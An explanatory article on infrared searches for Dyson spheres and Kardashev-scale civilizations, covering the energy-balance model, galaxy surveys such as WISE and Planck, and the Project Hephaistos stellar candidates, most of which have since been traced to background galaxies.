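# The missing Kardashev civilizations: what searches for waste heat have found

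## Why would a civilization that uses a star's light glow in the infrared?

Astronomers have searched infrared surveys of about 100,000 galaxies and millions of stars for civilizations that use the full power of a star or a galaxy, and have confirmed none. *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Dorminey, 2026) reports that two recent candidate stars were ruled out in August 2026, after observations with the James Webb Space Telescope showed that their extra infrared light came from galaxies behind them.

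Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, which in space can leave only as radiation. Objects at a few hundred kelvin radiate mostly in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 5 to 30 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint. A civilization that used a large share of its star's light should therefore make the star look unusually bright at those wavelengths.

### Kardashev's scale and Dyson's proposal

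In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by the power available to them. A Type I civilization has about as much as humanity had in 1964. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4×10²⁶ watts for a star like the Sun, and Type III uses all the starlight of its galaxy, about 4×10³⁷ watts. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = log₁₀(P / 1 MW) / 10, which puts humanity, at 1.7×10¹³ watts, near 0.7. Some papers mistakenly print 10 MW in the formula, and *Dyson Spheres*, a review by Wright (2020), corrects this error in his own earlier work. Astronomers now use the types loosely, and often call a civilization Type III if it has spread through its galaxy and uses a large part of the starlight.

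The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat in 1960, four years before the Kardashev scale, in a short *Science* paper titled *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He reasoned that because industry grows quickly and stars change slowly, any civilization we see has probably existed for millions of years. Growth of 1% a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years. He then checked that a solar system holds enough material to support such growth. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, and taking the planet apart would require about as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. From outside, such a system would be a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 K. It would give off as much power as the star inside it, but at infrared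 wavelengths around 10 micrometres.

Dyson expected population pressure to drive any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrializing. This is the weak part of the argument, because nobody can test it with only one known example. But a civilization that collects its star's light for any reason has to release the energy again as heat.

Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits, as he clarified the same year after readers took him to mean a solid shell. Wright explains why a rigid shell would fail. One reason is that the gravitational pulls between a star and a uniform shell around it cancel out, so nothing keeps the shell centred, and any small push would eventually send it drifting into the star. The name "Dyson sphere", which Kardashev apparently coined, now covers any such swarm.

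### The energy balance

Dyson's paper offered a wavelength to search. It did not offer a way to turn a measured brightness into a limit on how much power a civilization could be using. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, supplied one for the Ĝ search (short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), which Jason Wright leads from Penn State. If a civilization is in a steady state, the power it takes in equals the power it gets rid of:

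$$\alpha + \epsilon = \gamma + \nu$$

Each term is a fraction of the available starlight, which is the sunlight striking the planet for a planet-bound civilization like ours, the star's output for Type II, and the galaxy's output for Type III.

- α, the covering fraction, is the starlight that collectors intercept. Humanity's value is about 10⁻⁷, counting only solar panels.
- ε is power from every other source, such as fossil fuel or nuclear reactors. Humanity's value is about 10⁻⁴.
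- γ, the waste-heat fraction, is the power that leaves as thermal radiation. It is also about 10⁻⁴ for humanity, at a temperature near 285 K.
- ν is the power that leaves in any other form, for instance radio signals, neutrinos or the motion of spacecraft. For humanity it is negligible.

Human industry adds about 0.01% to the heat that Earth radiates. Life as a whole intercepts about 5% of the incoming sunlight and eventually returns all of it as heat, so α = γ = 0.05 for the biosphere.

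Most searches assume that α = γ, meaning that all the power comes from starlight and all of it ends as heat. The balance also covers civilizations with other power sources. One that fed a Jupiter mass into a spinning black hole over five billion years, at 40% efficiency, would generate about as much power as the Sun emits without covering any of its star. Its ε and γ would both be 1 and its α zero. The star would look normal in visible light, but the system would also emit infrared equal to the star's total output.

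### What the spectrum would look like

Treat the stars as ideal thermal emitters (blackbodies) at temperature T\*, and the waste heat as another at T_waste. Leaving out ν, and any dust, the light at wavelength λ is then proportional to

$$(1-\alpha)\,B_\lambda(T_*) + \gamma\left(\frac{T_*}{T_{\rm waste}}\right)^4 B_\lambda(T_{\rm waste})$$

where B is the Planck function, the brightness of a blackbody at each wavelength. The first term is the dimmed starlight and the second is the waste heat. The fourth power enters because a cool surface radiates so feebly that it must be very large to shed the same power.

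At long wavelengths, the brightening simplifies to 1 − α + γ(T\*/T_waste)³. Wright and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.15, stars at 4,000 K (typical of the red giants that supply much of a galaxy's light) and waste heat at 255 K. The brightening is then a factor of about 580, or nearly 7 magnitudes (5 magnitudes are a factor of 100).

The figure is too high for the wavelengths that the surveys use. The simplification holds for the 255 K material only at wavelengths well beyond 56 micrometres, and such material shines brightest near 11. At 12 micrometres the full Planck function gives

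$$\frac{B(255\ \mathrm{K})}{B(4000\ \mathrm{K})} = \frac{e^{1199/4000}-1}{e^{1199/255}-1} \approx \frac{0.350}{109} \approx 0.0032$$

Multiplying by (4000/255)⁴, which is about 60,500, and then by 0.15 gives 29. The surviving starlight adds 0.85, for a total of about 30. The same sum at other wavelengths, including the four at which NASA's WISE satellite mapped the sky in 2010, gives:

| Wavelength | Brightness relative to the same galaxy without collectors | Change in magnitudes |
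|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.85 | 0.2 fainter |
| 3.4 micrometres | 0.85 | 0.2 fainter |
| 4.6 micrometres | 0.90 | 0.1 fainter |
| 12 micrometres | 30 | 3.7 brighter |
| 22 micrometres | 135 | 5.3 brighter |
| Long-wavelength approximation | 580 | 6.9 brighter |

The published example overstates the signal by a factor of about 19 at 12 micrometres and 4 at 22, but the case for looking in the mid-infrared is still strong. A 15% dimming in visible light would go unnoticed in almost any galaxy, because nobody knows independently how bright the galaxy should be, whereas a 30-fold brightening in the mid-infrared would be hard to miss. Even γ = 0.01 would make a dust-free galaxy about three times brighter at 12 micrometres and ten times brighter at 22.

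### Why a few hundred kelvin

All of this assumes that the waste heat comes out at roughly room temperature. A civilization might prefer colder radiators because they would let it get more useful work from the starlight. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_waste/T\* of the incoming energy into work (the Carnot limit), where T\* is the star's temperature. For a Sun-like star at 5,800 K and radiators at 290 K, the limit is 95%. Cooling the radiators to 29 K raises it only to 99.5%. But the heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder radiators would need 10,000 times the area. A swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to become a hundred times wider.

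Wright and colleagues take 150 to 600 K as the reasonable range for the temperature of the waste heat. The area needed to radiate the heat varies by a factor of about 250 across this range, and the peak wavelength shifts from about 19 micrometres at 150 K to 5 at 600 K. At around 300 K, most rocks and metals are solid and complex molecules can form, which makes construction easier. The range reflects a judgement about engineering, and physics permits temperatures down almost to the 2.7 K of the cosmic background.

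Later work has made both ends of the temperature range less strict. Computers benefit more from running cold than engines do, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls in proportion to the temperature. Going from 290 K to 29 K would allow roughly ten times as many computations from the same star, according to the formulas derived in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023). This is a much larger gain than the extra 4.5 percentage points of work an engine would get, but it still requires 10,000 times the area. Doubling the mass of a computing swarm increases its computation by only about 20%.

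Wright finds that a civilization with little building material does best to put its collectors as close to the star as they can survive, because catching more light matters more than using it efficiently. The collectors could then be hot enough to radiate in the near-infrared or even in visible light. The usual temperature range is therefore more reliable for swarms that capture most of a star's output than for thin ones.

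### How the heat could escape notice

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) name only three seemingly modest assumptions behind the search: conservation of energy, thermodynamics and the impossibility of travel much faster than light. These guarantee that the energy a civilization uses escapes, but not quite that it escapes as infrared light.

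A civilization could send energy away in radio or laser beams, which would move that energy from γ (waste heat) to ν (other emission). The Carnot limit applies here too, so with radiators at 290 K, at least 5% of the collected starlight must still leave as heat. Beaming could therefore weaken a complete swarm's infrared signal by up to a factor of 20, but could not remove it.

A civilization could store the energy for even less time. The Sun's planets could hold around 10⁴³ ergs of chemical energy, which the Sun emits in about 80 years. Wright notes that a swarm trying to store its energy would soon break apart, first chemically and then gravitationally.

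Neutrinos are harder to dismiss, because machines that worked through the weak nuclear force could release their waste heat as neutrinos, and the 5% floor on infrared light would no longer hold. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Some civilizations might also have found a way to dump heat into dark matter or dark energy. But either escape could explain a universal absence only if practically every large civilization used it. Unknown physics could just as well make civilizations easier to find. An unlimited new source of energy would push γ above 1, and a galaxy full of civilizations using it would outshine its own stars in the infrared.

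### The trouble with dust

Dust has caused the searches much more trouble. Interstellar dust grains absorb starlight, warm up and radiate the energy in the infrared, as a swarm of collectors would. When Wright and colleagues fitted their formula to an ordinary spiral galaxy as though it held no dust, they got γ = 0.20 at 200 K. For a lenticular galaxy, a type with less gas and dust, the upper limit was 0.07. WISE could detect the waste heat of a civilization using 1% of a spiral's starlight, but brightness alone could not distinguish it from dust. Debris disks cause the same confusion around single stars.

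Spectra offer the most direct way to distinguish a swarm of collectors from dust. Dust contains silicates, which leave features near 9.7 and 18 micrometres, and it usually comes with polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, sooty carbon molecules that glow in distinct mid-infrared bands. A swarm should instead give a smooth curve. For a given power and area, blackbody radiation carries away the most entropy, so any other spectrum would mean that the builders had left usable energy unused. Dust features do not rule out a partial swarm in a dusty galaxy. Such a swarm could show up as bands too weak for the galaxy's rate of star formation, because the collectors would intercept the light that makes the molecules glow.

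Far-infrared light can also help distinguish a swarm from dust. Most interstellar dust is at 15 to 50 K, so a dusty galaxy should emit about a hundred times more far-infrared light than a warm swarm with the same mid-infrared brightness. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the merging galaxy NGC 7592. Adding far-infrared measurements from the Herschel space telescope put the temperature of any leftover heat at 53 K, which is what ordinary dust would give. The test can't reliably distinguish dust from a swarm that cold.

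Astronomers can also look for the gas that accompanies dust. Dusty galaxies contain carbon monoxide, which radio telescopes detect easily. A galaxy that emits a lot of mid-infrared light but has hardly any carbon monoxide would be difficult to explain with dust.

Existing optical spectra of millions of galaxies allow an easier test. Glowing hydrogen emits a red line about 2.86 times as bright as its blue-green line. Dust dims the blue-green line more, which raises the ratio, whereas a swarm that covers stars of every kind equally does not change it. Curtis and colleagues simulated galaxies with half their starlight covered, then fitted them with models that allowed only natural sources. The models needed so much dust that they predicted a ratio of about 7.5, when the true value was about 5. That gap is clear across many galaxies, but for any one galaxy with typical measurement errors it stayed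 below about 1.5 standard deviations, which is too small to be conclusive.

Images can also help distinguish waste heat from warm dust. Waste heat from a galaxy-wide civilization should follow the stars, while dust warmed by young stars follows the spiral arms. Dust around an active galactic nucleus, a central black hole that is pulling in matter, shines from the middle of the galaxy. This dust can be as warm as a swarm and have a nearly featureless spectrum, so in such galaxies the position of the infrared light may be more useful than its colour for telling the two apart.

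## Has any galaxy been found that gives off such heat?

Astronomers have found no such galaxy. They have looked for galaxies whose starlight is missing and for galaxies with too much infrared light, and the odd ones they found all have natural explanations, or probably do. The largest search covered about three million galaxies but could detect only swarms that hide all of a galaxy's starlight. The most sensitive covered 129 galaxies and could detect swarms that use a few percent of it.

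### Galaxies too faint for their mass

The earliest search, *Placing a limit on star-fed Kardashev type III civilisations* (Annis 1999), looked for missing starlight rather than infrared light. A heavier galaxy normally gives off more light, and its stars move faster because its gravity is stronger. For spirals, this produces the Tully-Fisher relation between rotation speed and luminosity. For ellipticals, whose stars move in random directions, a similar relation links the stars' speeds, the galaxy's radius and its surface brightness. A civilization that covered the stars would block their light without changing the galaxy's mass, so the galaxy would look too faint for the speed of its stars.

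Galaxies naturally scatter around these relations, so Annis counted only those at least four times (1.5 magnitudes) too faint, meaning at least 75% of the expected starlight is missing. He found none. His abstract gives the sample as 137 galaxies, while later papers give 57 spirals and 106 ellipticals, a total of 163.

Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, repeated the test on 1,359 disk galaxies. Astronomers normally use the Tully-Fisher relation to work out distances, by assuming that each galaxy is as luminous as its rotation implies. A search for galaxies that break the relation can't assume this, so the team used the distance of each galaxy's group instead. They kept only galaxies in groups with at least three measured members, which excluded more than two thirds of the catalogue.

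Eleven galaxies were at least 1.5 magnitudes fainter than expected. Four of them, including the most extreme, belong to two small groups. In each group, the only other measured galaxy is about three magnitudes too bright and probably skewed the distance estimate for the whole group. Another of the eleven has a catalogue entry that must be wrong, because correcting its brightness for dust made it fainter instead of brighter. None of the eleven had a shape or infrared brightness that made it a strong candidate. Zackrisson and colleagues conclude that at most 3% of nearby disk galaxies have such a civilization, or about 0.3% if all eleven have ordinary explanations.

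This method does not depend on where the energy goes, because a civilization that got rid of its heat as neutrinos, or at a temperature nobody had searched, would still dim its galaxy. But the civilization would have to cover most kinds of star, since ordinary stars like the Sun and evolved giants each supply about half the light at the wavelength the team used. The method would also miss a galaxy that had lost more than 90% of its light, because it would have been too faint to enter the catalogue.

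### The WISE search

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for the heat itself. They searched the WISE catalogue for sources that were extended, because dusty stars and very distant galaxies, which can look like waste heat, usually appear as points. They then narrowed the list in steps:

| Sources remaining | Number |
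|---|---|
| Extended at 12 micrometres, and at least 10° from the plane of the Milky Way | 202,851 |
| After removing flagged image artefacts | 132,651 |
| After removing the Milky Way's bulge and crowded parts of the Large Magellanic Cloud and Orion | 97,491 |
| After removing objects with the colours of plain stars | 75,846 |
| After inspecting the images by eye and removing duplicates | 31,597 |
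| With γ of at least 0.25 by any of four ways of measuring brightness | 3,145 |
| Truly extended, with γ above 0.25 by the most suitable measurement | 563 |

The calculation of γ treated every galaxy as an old elliptical with almost no dust, and counted any mid-infrared light beyond what such a galaxy would emit as waste heat. This describes most galaxies poorly, but it overestimates γ, because light from any extra dust is counted as waste heat.

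The galaxy with the highest γ, 0.85, was NGC 4355, which has an active nucleus hidden by dust. Fifty galaxies had γ above 0.5, including Arp 220, a well-known starburst (a galaxy forming stars unusually fast). Griffith and colleagues presume that all 50 are natural, and most likely dusty starbursts, but they did not verify this rigorously.

The often-quoted figure of 100,000 galaxies is an estimate of how many would have made the list if they had given off enough waste heat. Counting the sample itself would have missed many ellipticals, which the colour cut had removed, and some galaxies too faint at 12 micrometres to appear without waste heat. The team instead matched WISE's sources with a catalogue of galaxies from 2MASS, a near-infrared survey of the whole sky, and counted those large enough for WISE to resolve at 12 micrometres. They measured sizes at 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres, where stars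 shine with or without waste heat. One band gave 111,617 galaxies and the other 104,039.

This result rules out only civilizations that turn more than 85% of their galaxy's starlight into warm waste heat, so the 100,000 galaxies could still contain aliens. A star like the Sun supplies about one hundred-billionth of a large galaxy's light, so a billion complete Dyson spheres around such stars would give a γ of only 0.01. Even a civilization using a third of the starlight would have put its galaxy among the 563 red sources, where the galaxy could easily have been mistaken for a starburst.

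Griffith and colleagues also checked some "dark" galaxies, which have plenty of hydrogen gas but no visible stars. A completely covered galaxy might look like this, and a search for dimmed galaxies would miss it. The team found no mid-infrared light from any of these galaxies.

### If the energy is not starlight

The limit of 85% assumes that the civilization runs on starlight. In that case the stars WISE sees are only the uncovered part, a fraction 1 − γ of the total, and the waste heat is a fraction γ. Dividing one by the other gives

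$$\frac{\text{waste heat}}{\text{visible starlight}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If the civilization has another source of power and covers no stars, the visible starlight is the galaxy's total starlight, and this ratio is the waste heat divided by that total. A γ of 0.85 then means that the waste heat is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times the starlight, and a γ of 0.5 means that the two are equal.

*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) reports that Wright and colleagues used this kind of limit to draw an inference about physics. No galaxy in the WISE search gives off vastly more heat than its stars could supply, so unlimited "free" energy is either impossible or unused on that scale in all these galaxies. We can't tell which from this result, and we would see the same thing if nobody lived in them.

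### Checking the red galaxies by radio

Garrett (2015), in *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample*, found a way to check many of the red sources together, which was faster than studying them one at a time. Ordinary galaxies that are bright in the infrared are also bright in radio waves. Their massive young stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and when the stars explode they leave behind fast electrons that emit radio waves. Waste heat would add infrared light without a matching increase in radio emission.

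Garrett examined 93 of the Ĝ sources. For the 92 with the necessary data, he compared their brightness at 22 micrometres with their brightness at a radio wavelength of 20 centimetres, and expressed the ratio as a base-10 logarithm, q. The average q was 1.35, against 0.87 for a comparison set of 124 galaxies. Relative to their radio emission, the Ĝ galaxies were therefore about three times brighter in the mid-infrared than the comparison set, as expected, because Griffith and colleagues had picked them for being bright there. Nine had q above 2, a ratio of more than 100. At least three of the nine, including NGC 4355, have ordinary explanations, such as a hidden active nucleus or a starburst. Nobody had studied the others in much detail.

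Garrett concluded that the vast majority of the sources, if not all, are natural. This conclusion is convincing for galaxies in which waste heat would outshine everything else. The test is less useful for partial swarms, because a swarm that tripled a galaxy's light at 22 micrometres would raise q by only 0.48, and the whole sample's q is already that far above that of the comparison galaxies.

### Tighter limits in 2026

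Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used WISE data to calculate how much waste heat each galaxy could emit if all its light at 12 or 22 micrometres were waste heat. They added a margin of three standard deviations for measurement error and kept the lower of the two limits. For 19,617 nearby galaxies, the median upper limit at 300 K was about 540 million times the Sun's luminosity, or 1.8% of the 30 billion Suns they assumed for a galaxy like the Milky Way.

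They then used a standard rule to set an upper limit on how common such civilizations could be. If a fraction f of galaxies have one that a search would detect, the chance of finding none in N galaxies is (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−fN). That chance falls to 5% when fN is about 3. Finding none in N galaxies therefore gives a 95% upper limit on f of about 3/N, which for 19,617 galaxies is about 1 in 6,500.

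The rule works only if a real civilization would have counted as a find. But for any given amount of waste heat, Huang and colleagues include in N only the galaxies whose caps are below that amount. A galaxy that really gave off that much heat would have a higher cap, so it would be left out of N instead of counting as a find. For instance, they report that at most 0.016% of galaxies turn 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K. But about 5% of their sample, nearly 1,000 galaxies, have caps above that level, and the caps alone can't rule out that any of them gives off that much heat. The figure of 1 in 6,500 is reliable only for waste heat above 48 billion Suns, the highest cap in the sample at 300 K, which is more than the total output they assumed for the Milky Way.

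Curtis and colleagues object that a method of this kind can't detect waste heat, identify candidates or distinguish the heat from dust. They also point out that the percentages depend on assuming that every galaxy is as luminous as the Milky Way. In a galaxy a tenth as bright, the median cap would be 18% of the starlight. Finally, they object that Huang and colleagues removed galaxies with the colours of active nuclei or starbursts, where waste heat would be hardest to tell from natural emission.

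Huang and colleagues address some of this in their paper. Their population limits are in solar luminosities, so they do not need the Milky Way figure. Subtracting an estimate of the starlight changes the limits by 2.5% at most, and putting the removed galaxies back makes almost no difference. The last test is a weak answer, though, because it only shows that N stays about the same. If the removed galaxies did have civilizations, they would count as finds, and the rule for zero finds would no longer apply.

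Curtis and colleagues studied far fewer galaxies but had much more data on each. They modelled the stars, dust and any active nucleus of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, both with and without a swarm. The ultraviolet and visible light show how much starlight the dust is absorbing, which limits how much of the infrared light can come from dust.

To learn what they could detect, they made 11 copies of each galaxy's data and added the signal of a 300 K swarm with covering fractions from 0 to 50%, which gave 1,419 test cases. They counted a detection only if including a swarm improved the fit by clearly more than enough to justify two extra adjustable parameters. Half of the ellipticals passed at a covering fraction of 4–5%. Spirals have more dust, and half of them passed only at about 20%. None of the 129 galaxies came close to passing without an added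 signal.

The rule for zero finds applies properly here because N is the number of test swarms that the team recovered. They recovered 112 at a covering fraction of 25%, so fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that large. They recovered 28 at 10% and 19 at 5%, which gives limits of 10.1% and 14.6%. These limits apply to swarms near 300 K and depend on the atlas's 129 well-studied galaxies being typical. Larger samples would lower the limits, but most galaxies have less data. Using only the bands that wide-field surveys provide, the team made no significant detections below a covering fraction of 15%, even in ellipticals.

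The tests also showed how a real swarm could go unnoticed. When the model did not include a swarm, it fitted the extra infrared light with an active nucleus or a recent burst of star formation that the galaxy did not have. Astronomers could already have catalogued a galaxy with a swarm as having one of these instead, and this could be true of the 50 reddest Ĝ galaxies too.

An active nucleus can also be mistaken for a swarm. M77, a spiral about 46 million light years away, is known to have a powerful active nucleus wrapped in dust. When the model included a swarm, the best fit was one at about 480 K covering 18% of the starlight, with almost no active nucleus. Without a swarm, the model needed a powerful nucleus, and the data were not enough to tell which version was right. Curtis and colleagues then fitted the centre and the outer part separately. The covering fraction was 24% in the centre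 and 10% in the outer part. The outer value was consistent with zero at about two standard deviations, and some light from the nucleus had leaked into that region. The concentration of the signal at the centre suggests that it comes from the nucleus rather than a swarm.

### Cold swarms and faint stars

The limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only to swarms warmer than 100 K. A swarm colder than about 25 K would emit outside all the bands they used, so they could not tell its galaxy from one with fewer stars.

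Lacki had searched for the coldest possibility, a galaxy inside an opaque screen only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background. He argues that such a screen could be easier to build than a Dyson sphere around every star. Much of a galaxy's light comes from red giants, and a sphere of habitats around just one could take as much material as a thousand Jupiters. The screen could consist of tiny antennas floating between the stars. If they were made of ideal carbon nanotubes, their total mass would need to be about 70,000 times the Sun's.

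Such a galaxy would be a bright microwave source with a distinctive spectrum. Lacki looked for one in the catalogue of the Planck satellite, which mapped the microwave background. Of the 781 sources he matched between 100 and 217 gigahertz, nine had roughly the right spectral slope. All nine were natural, including several starburst galaxies, a carbon star surrounded by dust and, again, M77. Planck would have detected a shrouded galaxy like the Milky Way up to about 2.3 billion light years away, and some three million galaxies lie within that distance. Lacki takes this and the earlier null results to mean that Type III civilizations essentially do not exist in the observable universe, which makes him pessimistic about our own prospects.

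However, his search excludes only complete screens. Neither his search nor the mid-infrared searches put much of a limit on a partial swarm as cold as interstellar dust.

A civilization might also cover only the faint stars, an idea Lacki explored in a 2019 paper that Curtis and colleagues describe. Small stars are far more numerous than bright ones and last much longer, so they would supply energy more steadily. Covering only these would give the galaxy unusual colours but little waste heat. By the rough figures in Lacki's 2016 paper, stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97% of the starlight. A civilization could therefore cover every star fainter than the Sun, most of the stars in a galaxy, and have a γ of only about 0.03. Curtis and colleagues recovered test swarms of that strength in just 15% of their ellipticals, and a swarm in a typical spiral would need a γ about seven times as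 high to be detected.

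## Has any star in the Milky Way been found with a Dyson sphere?

No star has a confirmed Dyson sphere. The largest recent search, Project Hephaistos at Uppsala University in Sweden, narrowed about five million nearby stars to seven candidates in 2024. Astronomers have since traced the infrared light from three of them to galaxies far behind the stars, and have strong or suggestive evidence of the same for three more. The seventh has no explanation yet.

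The first searches used IRAS, a satellite that mapped 96% of the sky in 1983 and catalogued about 250,000 infrared sources. Jugaku and Nishimura looked for Sun-like stars that were too bright at 12 micrometres for their near-infrared brightness. According to Griffith and colleagues, the pair found no nearly complete Dyson sphere around 365 Sun-like stars within 25 parsecs (about 80 light years), or around another 180 within the same distance.

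Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, used the IRAS satellite's spectrometer to look for the smooth spectrum of a blackbody. From about 11,000 sources, he kept 6,521 whose colours implied temperatures of 100 to 600 K. He then removed the types of spectrum that show obvious dust features, most sources that were already firmly identified, and poor fits to a blackbody. This left a few ambiguous candidates, which mostly resembled dusty stars. One of them, IRAS 20369+5131, had an almost featureless spectrum at 376 K, but Carrigan thought it was probably a distant red giant. The spectrometer could have detected a complete sphere around a Sun-like star up to 300 parsecs away, a volume that holds about a million such stars.

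### Why single stars are harder to judge

A star can have an infrared excess for many ordinary reasons. Young stars are surrounded by gas and dust left over from their formation, and dying stars blow off dusty shells. Stars between these stages can have debris disks, which form when asteroids and comets collide and break into dust.

Debris disks are especially hard to distinguish from Dyson spheres because, in the simplest model, a thin disk that absorbs 10% of a star's light has exactly the same spectrum as a Dyson swarm with a covering fraction of 10%. Most debris disks are cold, at 10 to 100 K, and absorb less than 1% of the light, but a few "extreme" ones are warmer and absorb more.

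The excess may also come from a dusty galaxy in the background. WISE blurs a point of light to about 6.5 arcseconds across at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a galaxy appears within a few arcseconds of a star, WISE records them as one object. This matters most for M dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, because they are so faint that even a very distant galaxy can outshine them in the mid-infrared.

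### From five million stars to seven

Project Hephaistos began by counting how many stars could have a Dyson sphere. In *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) calculated how spheres at 100 to 1,000 K, covering 1 to 90% of a star, would change its brightness and colour. They then counted how many stars looked at least that red in data from WISE and Gaia, a European satellite that measures the distances to stars.

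Among 270,000 stars within 100 parsecs, at most about 1 in 50,000, or about five stars, could have a 300 K Dyson sphere covering 90% of the star. Among 290 million stars within 5,000 parsecs, the upper limit was about 1 in 1,250, or 230,000 stars. The limits are weaker at large distances because many sources are too faint for WISE, and weaker for low covering fractions because more natural objects have a modest infrared excess.

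*Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) then examined the stars within 300 parsecs individually. It used the measured brightness of 265 normal stars to calculate how each would look with a range of Dyson spheres, which gave 220,745 models to compare with the observed stars.

| Stars remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs, in the Gaia, 2MASS and WISE catalogues | about 5 million |
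| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Typically within 0.2 magnitudes of a Dyson-sphere model | 11,243 |
| Outside dusty nebulae, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No clear sign of youth, variability, a companion star or an extended shape | 5,137 |
| Signal at least 3.5 times the noise at both 12 and 22 micrometres | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

At the last step, 328 of the 368 candidates turned out to be blends with a neighbouring source. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G. All were M dwarfs between about 470 and 900 light years away. The best-fitting models had spheres at 100 to 275 K that covered 3 to 16% of the star. Suazo and colleagues stressed that it was premature to attribute the infrared light to Dyson spheres.

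### How the candidates fell

Radio surveys raised the first doubts about the candidates. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources within about six arcseconds of A, B and G. Only about 0.5% of M dwarfs give off detectable, persistent radio waves, so three of the seven candidates would be unlikely to do so. They suggested that the sources were hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs). Thick dust hides the active nucleus of such a galaxy at short wavelengths but glows strongly at 12 and 22 micrometres, where the candidates had excess emission. Sharper radio observations in 2025 confirmed that the source near G is an active galactic nucleus more than five arcseconds from the star.

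*Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) reported normal masses, sizes and temperatures for all seven stars. Its optical spectra of stars A and D showed none of the hydrogen emission expected when gas falls onto a young star. This made a young star's disk unlikely. An extreme debris disk was still possible, although nobody had seen one around an M dwarf without such emission.

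*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on the stars. At 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres, where most of the light should come from the star, the centre was within an arcsecond of the star for the six candidates other than G. At 12 micrometres, it was 3.8 arcseconds from C, 2.7 from B, 1.3 from D, 1.2 from E, and less than one from A and F.

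These shifts are weaker evidence than they look. Ren and colleagues measured ordinary M dwarfs of similar brightness in the same way, and by their fit about half of such stars would have a 12-micrometre shift as large as B's, and a third would have one as large as C's. Only B's shift at 4.6 micrometres clearly stood out, at about 2.5 standard deviations, and that figure is uncertain by about 1.5. The comparison may be too strict, though, because some of the control stars could also be blends with galaxies. They had to be detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and fewer than 1% of M dwarfs are.

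The case against B and C is strong because another object lies near the shifted position of each one's infrared light. B's 12-micrometre light is centred half an arcsecond from a radio source with a spectrum typical of an active nucleus. C's is centred 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that a near-infrared catalogue classes as a probable galaxy. A's radio source is too close to the star for the survey images to separate the two. C has no radio source, but this is weak evidence against a hot DOG there, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known hot DOGs.

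Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, used the James Webb telescope to image D and E at 5.6, 10 and 15 micrometres. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, and these galaxies explain the excess infrared light. A sphere at the temperature suggested for these candidates would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for Webb to separate from its star. In D, the star supplies about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only 2% at 15. Where the team could measure the stars separately from the galaxies, they were no brighter than ordinary M dwarfs.

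Spectra confirmed that the infrared sources are far outside the Milky Way. The galaxy behind D has a redshift of 0.92, so its light left about 7.5 billion years ago, and it resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy. The one behind E, at redshift 0.41, is a dusty starburst. For E, WISE recorded about three times as much light at 22 micrometres as the Webb spectrum shows. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest that differences in the measured area and in the background subtraction may contribute, but they have not found the cause.

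| Candidate | What astronomers found near the star | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away | Suggestive evidence of a background galaxy |
| B | Radio source about 2.6 arcseconds away, close to the 12-micrometre light | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | Probable galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, close to the 12-micrometre light | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
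| D | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, redshift 0.92 | Ruled out |
| E | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, redshift 0.41 | Ruled out |
| F | No known source within 5 arcseconds | Unexplained |
| G | Active nucleus more than 5 arcseconds away | Ruled out |

F remains a candidate, but a weak one. Its signal at 12 micrometres is only 5.7 times the noise, and published estimates of its properties disagree. Suazo and colleagues list a sphere at 137 K covering 3% of the star, while Korn and colleagues give 176 K and 17%. Ren and colleagues had rated the evidence of contamination as weak for D, E and F alike, but Webb images then showed galaxies behind D and E. The lack of an obvious contaminating source near F is therefore little reason to rule one out. F is not part of the Webb programme that observed D and E.

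### How the odds of contamination went wrong

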